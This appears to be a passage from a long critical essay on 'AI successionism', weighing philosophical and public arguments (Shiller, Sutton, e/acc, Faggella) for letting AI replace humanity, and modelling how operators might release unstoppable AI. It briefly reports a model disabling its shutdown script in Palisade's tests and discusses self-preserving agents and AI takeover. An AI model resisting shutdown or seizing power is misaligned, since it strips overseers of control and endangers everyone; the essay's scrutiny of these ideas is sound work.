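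The example also forces a choice between humans and machines. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece against utilitarian influence on AI, describes a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. On the Earth of the example, 0.01% would support only a million people. A civilisation that had spread into space and controlled ten thousand times as much could support all 10 billion humans on that share, at a loss of less than 0.01% of total welfare. Even a total utilitarian would then gain almost nothing from human extinction. AI Frontiers objects that people who offer humanity a tiny share would still choose the AIs if they had to choose. That may be true of them, but it doesn't show that they will have to.

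### Beings who might never exist

The calculation also gives possible beings the same weight as people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this equal weighting in 1967. On his view, as Torres explains it, it isn't bad for people to freely decide not to have children, even if humanity dies out as a result. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. Beings who never exist can't reject anything, so she argues that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now.

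If possible beings have no claim to be created, the artificial world's 800 units give us no reason to create it, however likely its inhabitants are to be happy. Most of the human world's 50 units don't count either, because people who would be born centuries from now are also merely possible. Only the interests of people alive today remain. The happiness of machines can't make up for any harm that replacement would do to them, but if replacement wouldn't affect them, they may do as they please. On this view, there is no duty either to replace humanity or to continue it. Anyone who wants humanity to go on needs another reason, such as Scheffler's argument that the living need people to come after them.

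Shiller calls it extreme to hold that we owe future generations little. If only people alive now counted, we could leave a planet wrecked by climate change to people born in three hundred years. A more moderate position is that we needn't create anyone, but whoever does exist should have a good life. This avoids the climate problem and makes the number of artificial beings irrelevant, which removes most of their advantage in the numerical example. But Shiller's argument still applies, because if somebody is going to live here after us, a life at 8 is still better than a life at 5.

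Joanna Bryson proposed avoiding the choice altogether. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), she argued in 2010 that we are obliged not to build machines to which we would have obligations, because they would take resources from those who already have moral claims and might lead us to dehumanise real people. This policy wrongs no possible beings if they have no claim to exist. But Shiller's calculation requires that they have one, and in that case the policy could prevent an enormous amount of happiness. Bryson could still reply that nobody has shown how to tell a happy machine from one that only acts happy.

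### Whether the successors would feel anything

Shiller thinks that a machine that copied what our neurons do would act just as we do, and that we would be under considerable pressure to believe it had experiences. He grants that it is "very reasonable" to think we could never know, but replies that this doubt does not answer the moral question. If science someday removes the doubt, people who based their objection on it will have to find another or accept replacement.

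Danaher is less troubled by the possibility that artificial offspring would feel nothing. He says we can't observe other people's experiences either, but we infer them from their behavior, and we should do the same with artificial offspring. He thinks this should worry us no more than the possibility that future humans will be philosophical zombies, who act like us but have no inner life.

The two cases are less alike than he suggests. You know that your own brain produces experiences, and other people have the same kind of brain, shaped by the same genes and evolution. That gives you evidence of their experiences beyond their behaviour, which you may not have for a machine. An AI trained on billions of pages of human writing could also describe heartbreak convincingly whether or not it had ever felt anything, so its talk about feelings is much weaker evidence than a person's.

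In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander worries that only a few of the many useful ways to process information may involve consciousness. Evolution might have happened on one of these, while engineers who care only about performance choose one without it. He thinks a future without consciousness might be a total loss. Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* likewise finds it unlikely that a superintelligence without consciousness would be a satisfactory successor.

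Consciousness may not be the only thing that matters. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that digital minds might lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires. If welfare consists in getting what you want, a machine that feels nothing might still have some welfare, and the worst case in the example would be worth more than zero. Still, it would be strange to give up every human life for a world where desires are satisfied but no one is conscious of it.

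Uncertainty gives us a strong reason to wait. If we replace humanity too early and the machines feel nothing, the loss is permanent, whereas if we wait and they would have been happy, we lose only the years of waiting. If their civilisation would last a million years, we would lose one ten-thousandth of its total welfare by first spending a century on research into consciousness. The 6.25% threshold applies only to someone who must decide today and can never learn any more. Shiller sets no such deadline, and his thesis applies only once we can create beings with better lives.

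An AI would need more than consciousness to be a good successor. Alexander imagines a hopeful future in which AIs live alongside people, then settle the galaxy, keep making art that we might not understand, and remember humans fondly. He contrasts it with one where an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would judge a successor partly by whether it consisted of many distinct individuals, since a million copies of one model might behave more like a hive mind than a nation. He would also look for art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any AI would study physics because it is useful, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and an AI optimised hard for a single goal could lose it.

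Alexander also doesn't expect humans to preserve these traits by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but after that the humans no longer helped. He expects the same to happen in other partnerships between humans and AI.

Alexander's list makes Shiller's second assumption look optimistic. Shiller imagines designers who choose each trait of their creations, including whether they gamble. Companies now train AI models on examples and rewards, then test how the models behave. This is how OpenAI ended up with a model that disabled its shutdown script in most of Palisade's runs. Future designers may have much better control. Until they do, the table's row for sentient machines that suffer deserves as much attention as its row for machines 1,600 times as happy as we are.

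### The people who would have to agree

Shiller's plan depends on consent, which makes it very hard to carry out. Torres cites estimates that as few as 150 people might be enough to keep the species going. If one person in a thousand refused to take part, a population of 10 billion would still leave 10 million people. Growing by 1% a year, they would reach 10 billion again in about 700 years. Voluntary extinction therefore needs almost everyone to agree in every generation. Since Shiller accepts that people may have a right to choose what kind of children they have, the most he could expect is a smaller humanity living beside its artificial successors, which is close to what Danaher wants.

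Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. Some philosophers think only the process can be bad, because afterwards nobody is left to be harmed. Others also count what the world would lose, such as future happiness, unfinished science or beings who can act morally. Nearly everyone agrees that killing people is wrong, including most of those who think the world would be better without us. Benatar, for example, rejects any extinction that involves killing.

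People who worry mainly about what the world would lose without humans may find replacement easier to accept, because machines might supply it. Some philosophers also define humanity broadly enough to include such machines. Torres notes that Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. On that definition, an AI could kill every person alive without causing human extinction, since the AI would count as humanity. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what the word means. Two people can therefore both say they want to prevent human extinction while one of them is helping to build machines to replace us.

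These questions remain unsettled in the journals. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggested that artificial successors could preserve what is valuable about humanity if a disaster such as climate change or an incurable virus threatened to end it. They treat successors as insurance, so their proposal gives no reason to hasten humanity's end. Torres objected that it was a kind of "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), Vilaça replied that Torres's reasoning goes wrong at several points. This exchange is more about how to discuss extinction by AI than about Shiller's premises.

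Anyone who released an unstoppable AI to replace humanity would break Shiller's conditions, since nobody else would have agreed to it. A strict total utilitarian can't object to the lack of consent in itself, because consent matters only through its effects on total welfare. In the invented example, suppose the suffering caused by forcing people aside cancelled another 50 units. Replacement would still produce more welfare, 750 units to 50. Hendrycks fears that some utilitarians will reason this way and release AIs to disempower humans who insist on keeping control. Ruling this out requires treating consent as a limit on what anyone may do to increase the total.

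### The charge of prejudice

Shiller suspects that people resist his conclusion because they favour their own species, much as others have favoured their own sex or race. This preference is often called speciesism, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of it. The charge has some force, since it is hard to see why the same pain should matter less in a being with circuits instead of cells.

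Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He argued that this preference differs from racism. Racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims about the intelligence or character of other groups, but someone who rescues a stranger because "she's a human being" isn't claiming that humans are superior. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could matter more or less than other creatures. He thought we have only our own point of view, and that caring about human life from within it is not a mistake.

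Williams tested this with a story about wise, fair and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would go better without us. If preferring humans were a mere prejudice, we should help them remove us. Williams thought the only question left at that point is which side you are on.

The obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about a race war. Loyalty doesn't make every act on behalf of one's group acceptable. But people can defend their families against removal without being entitled to rob the neighbours, and a preference for humans can work the same way. It would allow us to refuse to disappear, but not to torture a sentient AI or pretend that its pain didn't count.

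Alexander has a similar story in which an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious, with their own hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to stop them. He thinks this is no more speciesist than it was racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. The aliens would violate our rights to life, liberty and property, and beings who do that are less superior than they believe. This defence is simpler than Williams's because it doesn't depend on any special loyalty to humans. However, it applies only to replacement by force. If humanity dwindled peacefully, as Shiller proposes, nobody's rights would be violated.

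The AI researcher Nina Panickssery objects to peaceful replacement too. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory of value on which only biological humans count, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to similar strangers. She wouldn't have her relatives sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to feel differently about her species. She would accept very gradual change, in which each generation comes from the one before and the earlier generation approves of the later. She contrasts our slow evolution from apes with an imagined case in which apes farm llamas, and the llamas become clever and good, gently sterilise the apes and take over.

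Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference into her. One could reply that biology also gave us a taste for hurting rivals, which we try to overcome. A preference's evolutionary origin neither supports nor discredits it. What matters is whether we still want to have the preference after thinking about it. On reflection, most people would like to be less cruel, but few parents would like to love their children no more than they love strangers.

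Her argument won't convince someone who feels no closer to humans ten thousand years from now than to machines, but it doesn't need to. She is explaining why people who want humanity to continue may insist on it without first proving that humans are the best possible beings. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who would overrule them.

### Keeping what already exists

Shiller challenged his critics to name something valuable in humans that artificial beings could not have. He considered naturalness and rejected it as arbitrary. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a better answer, though he was not responding to Shiller, in "Rescuing Conservatism", an essay published after his death in 2009. Cohen argued that to value a thing is partly to want that very thing to last, and not just to want as much value in the world as possible. If a museum dissolved an old painting and used its pigments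 to make a slightly finer one, the total value of the collection would go up, but a curator who agreed to this would not really have valued the painting. On this view, humans don't need a unique quality to be worth keeping. People, languages and cities that already exist are worth keeping, and something new can't replace a particular one just by being better.

Cohen thought a large enough gain could justify the loss of something valuable that already exists, so his view makes replacement harder to defend but doesn't forbid it. If existing value counted three times as much as new value, the human world in the example would be worth 150, and the threshold would rise from 6.25% to 18.75%. The people of the year 2300 don't exist yet, so a bias towards existing things can protect them only if humanity is itself a single valuable thing that continues through its members. That seems reasonable,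 since a choir can outlive all of its founders and the people who love it want it to continue.

Hendrycks tries to turn partiality into a formula. He proposes that a person or community multiply each being's well-being by how closely connected that being is to them, and add up the results. Connection depends mostly on sharing information that few others have, such as memories, relationships and local history. In a simplified version of the invented example, if humans count fully and unfamiliar machines count at 5%, the machines' 800 units of well-being shrink to 40, which is less than the humans' total.

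His formula also keeps a larger population from counting for more just because it is larger. Beings that carry the same piece of information split the credit for it equally. If *n* beings share a piece worth *H* and each has well-being *w*, together they contribute *n* × (*H*/*n*) × *w* = *H* × *w*. The number of beings cancels out, so a trillion interchangeable AIs contribute no more than one would.

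The same division applies to people. If thousands of villagers share the same customs and memories, each one's pain counts for less than it would in a smaller village, which is hard to believe. The formula's results also depend on who uses it. A population of AIs that applied it to themselves could rank humans as near-strangers, which is why Hendrycks wants AIs to build long, private histories with particular people before they get much autonomy. If that worked, the weight given to AIs would rise with every shared year, and the formula would give less and less reason to oppose letting them replace humanity.

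## Public arguments for an AI successor, 2015 to 2026

While philosophers discussed replacement in journals, some of the people who build and fund AI began to defend it. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued about it with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley, California, in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark was there and described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). As Tegmark tells it, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if we set digital minds free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "speciesist".

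The accusation leaves Musk's question unanswered, because someone can believe that silicon minds matter as much as human ones and still want to know whether a particular AI is about to kill everyone.

Tegmark was not a neutral witness. He shared Musk's worry, and Musk had given millions of dollars that year to an institute Tegmark had co-founded. The date is also uncertain. The New York Times placed the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson placed it at his 2013 party. Musk and Page may well have had the same argument twice. Page doesn't seem to have published his own version, so his reported words are weak evidence of a considered position. But he ran a company that had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Musk has since cited the quarrel as a reason for helping to found OpenAI as a rival.

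### Sutton's forecast

Richard Sutton has explained his own view at length. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
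2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI. The second outcome might count as enhancement rather than replacement, so a reader could accept every step of his argument without expecting humanity to end.

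Patel accepted all four steps. Sutton called them "clear and sure to happen", but small doubts about each step add up. If each has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is about 66%.

Humanity can also act together without a single point of view. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and did so without a world government or any agreement on how to live. AI is a harder case because it is far more profitable than refrigerants and nobody has a cheap substitute. Sutton may therefore be right that nobody will stop the research. But he needs to show that an agreement to stop it is out of reach, and the general lack of consensus doesn't show that.

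The claim about power is the most doubtful. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs were presumably cleverer than most politicians, but they didn't decide how the United States used the bombs. Sutton could reply that the gap between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between a superintelligence and any human, and that chimpanzees have little say in what happens to their forests. That is a good reply if the superintelligence has goals of its own. If it remains a tool, its owner gains the power, which might be a disaster but wouldn't be succession to AI.

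Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, in a 2023 talk in Toronto, questioned whether AI should always share human goals. Sutton proposed treating some AI systems more like citizens, but not others, such as self-driving vehicles. The forecast therefore depends partly on a choice he encourages people to make, because succession becomes more likely if they let powerful systems set their own goals.

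### What would make succession welcome

Sutton's four steps are a forecast and don't give a reason to want the outcome. Someone can accept a forecast very like his without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, for example, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but the only alternatives he could see involved everyone dying.

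The case for welcoming succession also needs the premise that a world run by the most intelligent beings would be at least as good as one that people continue to run. Sutton gives several reasons to accept it. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. It would be, but a laboratory could achieve this by building one superintelligence, studying it and switching it off.

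Sutton also asks us to take the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things that can themselves design. He classes plants, animals and people as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks we should be proud to start an age in which intelligent beings understand how intelligence works and can therefore change it at will.

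This puts the stages in order but doesn't rank them. The contrast between replication and design is also too sharp. Engineers design the training process of a current AI model, but they can't tell from its weights why it behaves as it does. Patel gave this as one reason for not wanting to hand over power quickly.

Sutton himself described a way designed minds could go wrong. An AI might send out many copies of itself to learn different things, then merge what they learned into one mind. He warned that the returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that absorbing it "could be your destruction". Sutton raised this as a security problem for AIs, but it is just as much a problem for anyone who wants to know what will succeed humanity, because a successor that humans had carefully checked might not stay the same for long.

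Another of his reasons is that the present isn't worth defending very hard. He thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad", that humanity's record is not very good, and that people who are content with the way things are will naturally distrust change. Patel answered that someone in Russia in the early 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting it, since the next government could be much worse.

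Sutton said we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel pointed out that the choice wouldn't settle much, because we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation of humans was going to be Nazis. The successors' behavior is what matters, so Patel suggested teaching AI to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. But parents teach their children not to steal without first settling what morality is.

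He has two replies to people who want to control what happens. The first is that most of them never had any control, since they don't decide who commands nuclear weapons or even how their own country acts. That is largely true, but people without control still have good reason to care whether those who have it are fit for it. Ordinary people also have some influence because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and they might lose that influence under a government of machines that didn't need them.

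The second reply is that wanting the future to go a particular way is "kind of aggressive", because other people want it to go differently, which leads to conflict. He warns against feeling entitled to a good position because we were here first. It is odd to direct this criticism only at those who want to keep humans in charge, because someone who starts an AI that nobody can stop also makes the future go a particular way, and gives everyone else even less chance to object.

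Sutton seems to see the force of this, because he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people", and called this a very important point. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He has proposed giving some advanced systems autonomy one day, which would mean releasing them, but he hasn't told anyone to release an unstoppable AI now. An operator who did so without asking would violate his condition that change be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his forecast that succession is inevitable, because if it will happen whatever people decide, their consent makes no difference.

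When critics say his view would let people die, Sutton replies that they assume a conflict that need not happen. In Toronto he compared AIs to people with different aims who live together peacefully most of the time. He also thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who spoke with him, said smarter beings had virtually never exterminated less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said his aim was to avoid dominance.

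History isn't so reassuring. The moa, a group of giant flightless birds, lived in New Zealand for millions of years and died out within about two centuries of the first people arriving. The settlers hunted them for food, not out of hostility, and the birds were large and slow to breed.

For an October 2025 article on people he described as "Cheerful Apocalyptics", David A. Price of the Wall Street Journal asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought humanity's disappearance would be OK if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he didn't explain how anyone could find out whether they were. Sutton therefore doesn't think a good future requires human survival, though he isn't indifferent to how people are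 treated.

### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

In May 2022, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the first reactions as a mixture of approval, criticism and bafflement. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He has since explained his ideas under his own name in interviews such as *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024), which introduces him as a quantum researcher and the founder of Extropic, an AI startup.

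The movement began among friends. In a March 2023 online conversation (transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023), Verdon recalled being troubled by the thought that life is pointless because the universe will eventually run down. He got past this through physics. He then met others online who shared his dislike of AI safety advocates and effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and often worry about AI. They saw both groups as hall monitors who wanted to control everyone's lives and were slowing down civilisation.

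Part of the theory dates from the 1990s, when the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence that was assembling itself out of human resources. He expected nothing human to survive it, and he found that prospect thrilling. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon's newsletter published in July 2022, credits Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but it promises a civilisation that grows and spreads to the stars.

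The *Notes* begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself so that it absorbs and gives off more of that energy. They infer that futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder) are far more likely. On this view, life spreads because living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Markets do the same on a larger scale by moving resources to the organisations that use them best. The *Notes* conclude that we should follow the "will of the universe" towards greater and smarter civilisations, and help the process along.

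The equation behind the first step is real physics. For a small system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature *T*, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running exactly backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = exp(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat that the process gives off and *k* is a constant of nature. If *Q* equals *kT*, the process is 2.7 times as likely as its reverse. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, it is about 22,000 times as likely. This explains why processes that give off a lot of heat, such as growing or burning, hardly ever reverse.

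However, the equation doesn't compare different futures. That comparison also depends on how easily each can start from the present situation. A can of petrol would give off a great deal of heat if it burned, but it can stand in a garage for decades. So it doesn't follow that the future that releases the most energy will always happen, and still less that the smartest one will. Burning a library produces entropy much faster than reading its books does. The *Notes* move from "entropy" to "utility" and "smarter civilizations" as if one led to the others, but nothing in the physics supports this.

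The *Notes* also use Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. They infer that regulation slows progress by reducing variety.

But selection itself reduces variety. In the earlier example of competing AI agents, the lax kind grew to more than 99% of the population, which would leave almost no variation for selection to act on. Unless new kinds of firm keep appearing, competition reduces the variety that the *Notes* defend. A superintelligence that beat every rival could end the process. Someone who takes Fisher's theorem seriously should want rules that stop any single AI from beating all its rivals, much as antitrust laws do for companies.

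Even if all of this science were correct and the universe did favour intelligent machines over people, Drexler's objection to the appeal to evolution would still apply. A reader of the *Notes* made the same point with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that she die and her nitrogen and phosphorus pass to younger living things. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but nobody would accept this as a reason to let her die.

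The *Notes* also contain a better argument that doesn't depend on physics. They warn that regulators work with crude models of a complicated world, that information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy, and that a mistake at the top affects everybody. Central planners have often failed for these reasons. This supports leaving many decisions about technology to people who can try things, notice what fails and change course. It doesn't support an irreversible step, because the advantage of trial and error is being able to stop after a mistake.

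E/acc comes closer than Sutton to recommending release now. The *Notes* have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", call for work on moving intelligence into non-biological forms, and set no test that an AI must pass first. They also call for faster development and freer markets, but don't tell anyone to start an agent that cannot be stopped. A company could follow most of their advice and keep a working off switch, though the *Notes* contain no objection to removing it.

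Verdon has been accused of indifference to human death. According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he replies that AI won't kill everyone because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This works as a defence of his motives, but as a prediction it assumes that an outcome won't happen if it is bad. The commenter supports that assumption with faith that markets will push AI towards what people value.

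Markets push companies to please their customers, so a product that kills its buyers will usually fail. Markets are much worse at protecting people who aren't customers, such as those who live downstream of a polluting factory. An AI that earned its own money and bought its own computing power might not need human customers at all.

The *Notes* respond separately to the worry about unconscious "zombie" AI, proposing that consciousness appears by itself once a mind is large and complex enough, and that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. No experiment supports either claim, and computers already beat people at chess, though few people think those computers are conscious.

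Technologists with money and influence soon took an interest in e/acc. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". This suggests that powerful people liked the movement's enthusiasm for speed, though Altman's post reads like a joke between rivals. None of it shows that the three men agreed that machines should replace people.

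### Faggella's conditions for a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, would hand over the future only to a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He has promoted the idea through articles, events and a podcast series. Sutton appeared in the second episode, titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

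Faggella starts by comparing consciousness, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, with humanity as the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have forms of happiness and value that we can't imagine, he asks why we wouldn't let it. He also borrows the philosopher Spinoza's word *potentia* for the whole range of powers that living things use to persist. These powers have grown from the first cells to human beings, and he wants them to keep growing. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in replacement and now argues against it, takes Faggella to mean that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

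Faggella's torch metaphor supports a less drastic conclusion than his. One torch can light another without going out, so AI could carry consciousness to other stars while people keep living on Earth. Ending humanity, or letting it die out, would be necessary only if there weren't enough resources for both.

Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious and capable of autopoiesis. Biologists use that word for the way a living thing constantly produces and maintains its own parts. Faggella uses it more broadly, for an ability to keep developing new powers, experiences and values. An AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips would not qualify if it felt nothing, or if it never came to care about anything except paperclips.

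Autopoiesis should be much easier to observe than consciousness. Researchers can watch an agent repair itself, acquire resources and add to its own abilities, but they have no accepted test of whether it feels anything. An AI that meets only the autopoiesis condition would be a self-preserving AI in the most worrying sense, able to look after itself indefinitely while perhaps feeling nothing.

Even a fairly good test of consciousness could mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one advanced AI in twenty is conscious, and that a test passes 95% of conscious AIs and 10% of unconscious ones. Among 1,000 AIs, it would pass about 47 of the 50 that are conscious and 95 of the 950 that aren't. Only a third of the AIs that passed would be conscious. The result would be worse if companies trained their systems to do well on the test, or kept building new ones until one passed.

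Neither trait guarantees decent behaviour. A conscious, endlessly inventive AI could be cruel, and people with both traits have started wars. Faggella's definition partly covers this, since few people would gladly put a cruel AI in charge. But it doesn't specify who "you" are. If one engineer gladly prefers the AI and a billion people don't, the definition doesn't require the engineer to wait for them.

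Until an AI has the required traits, Faggella wants people to stay in charge, the race to build superintelligence to slow down, and governments to cooperate to prevent reckless competition. In an interview for TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he said only that there should be the right amount of regulation. On the podcast London Futurists, he described a "political singularity", when the public realises that no political question matters more than whether, and on what conditions, to create an AI with godlike powers. His position therefore rules out releasing an uncontrolled system now but favours handing over power later, if a worthy AI exists.

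Other people accept a conditional handover for different reasons. The astronomer Martin Rees, the guest on Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design. Nina Panickssery opposes replacement, but in *Why I am not a successionist* she allows that building a worthy successor would be worthwhile if human extinction were nearly inevitable anyway. Her condition depends on humanity's prospects, whereas a sufficiently impressive AI could meet Faggella's even while humanity was doing well.

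### San Francisco and New York, 2025

Faggella held a symposium on the worthy successor at a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. Kylie Robison described it for WIRED in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025). About a hundred people came, including AI researchers and company founders. Faggella told Robison beforehand that the event was about a transition to posthuman life, not about AI that serves as humanity's tool forever.

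The speakers were more cautious than this suggests. The writer Ginevra Davis argued that it might be impossible to translate human values into AI, and that a machine should look for deeper values that don't depend on us. She called this "cosmic alignment". The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that building AI before we understand consciousness is risky, because we might enslave a machine that can suffer or trust a machine that cannot suffer. Faggella, who spoke last, argued that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered and that intelligence exists to find it. He calls this view "axiological cosmism", a name that recalls de Garis's Cosmists. But he also told the audience that the current race to build superintelligence was reckless.

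In the same article, he answered the charge of indifference to human death by telling Robison that his group did not advocate the destruction of humanity and that it advocated "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything". This is consistent with his conditions, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. But his answer is about timing, so it reassures people who fear a bad successor without addressing the objection of those who wouldn't want to be replaced even by a good one.

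The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. (One retelling puts it in 2023, but Samuel's Vox article, published in May 2026, dates it to "last September".) Organisers invited Samuel on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US government AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

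Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI models because they learn from human writing, and that "on the cosmic level" he was OK with it. But a library also preserves human writing, and few people would accept one in exchange for their lives. His remark is the clearest evidence from either event that someone inside a leading company holds this view, but it comes from only one unnamed man at a party. Samuel doesn't report what the man worked on or whether his opinion affected his work.

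One biologist in the group hoped instead to merge humans with AI. He would ask an AI to work out the best method, then take it "off the leash" to direct its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that journalists overlook people like him when they write only about those who want AI to take over. Many technologists reject an AI takeover but still hope that posthumans will displace our biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of the technologists themselves.

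Torres is right that this would be little comfort to someone who couldn't or didn't want to transform. But the two hopes have different implications for control. People who expect an AI to upload their minds or extend their lives need it to do what they ask, so they have a strong reason to keep control of it until it has done so. The biologist would give up that control and trust the AI to include him.

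## How an operator could accept a risk to everyone

An operator can put everyone at risk without wanting humanity replaced. Some operators misjudge the danger. Others understand it but expect a less careful rival to act first, or hope to gain so much that the risk seems worth taking.

### When the most optimistic group decides

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, where he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many parties can each take the same step alone, so whoever judges it most favorably decides for everyone.

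In their model, each party's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. Let *p* be the chance that one party mistakes a harmful step for a good one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* parties acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten groups each want only the common good but have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them releases a self-preserving AI. With fifty groups, the chance is 92%.

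There could be far more than fifty groups, because anyone who can rent a capable model might start a self-preserving agent. If a thousand operators each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging a dangerous release, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 63%.

Groups that read the same research and run the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. In the middle row of this table, a flawed test misleads all the groups at once 3% of the time, and their other errors are independent. Each group's chance of error is 5% in every row.

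| How the groups err | At least one of 10 releases | At least one of 50 releases | A majority of 10 approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 92% | About 3 in a million |
| Partly together | 21% | 66% | 3% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors make a release less likely, but when a release does happen, nobody objects because everyone has made the same mistake. A vote is almost useless in that case, though it protects very well against a mistake that only one group makes.

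Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies besides voting. The groups can share what they know before anyone acts. If they can't communicate, each can ask how much it would trust its own estimate if that estimate were the most optimistic of all. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated the prize's value. In one example, where both the true values and the errors are typically about 1 in size, each party should act only if the step seems worth more than 0.54 when there are two parties, or more than 1 when there are four.

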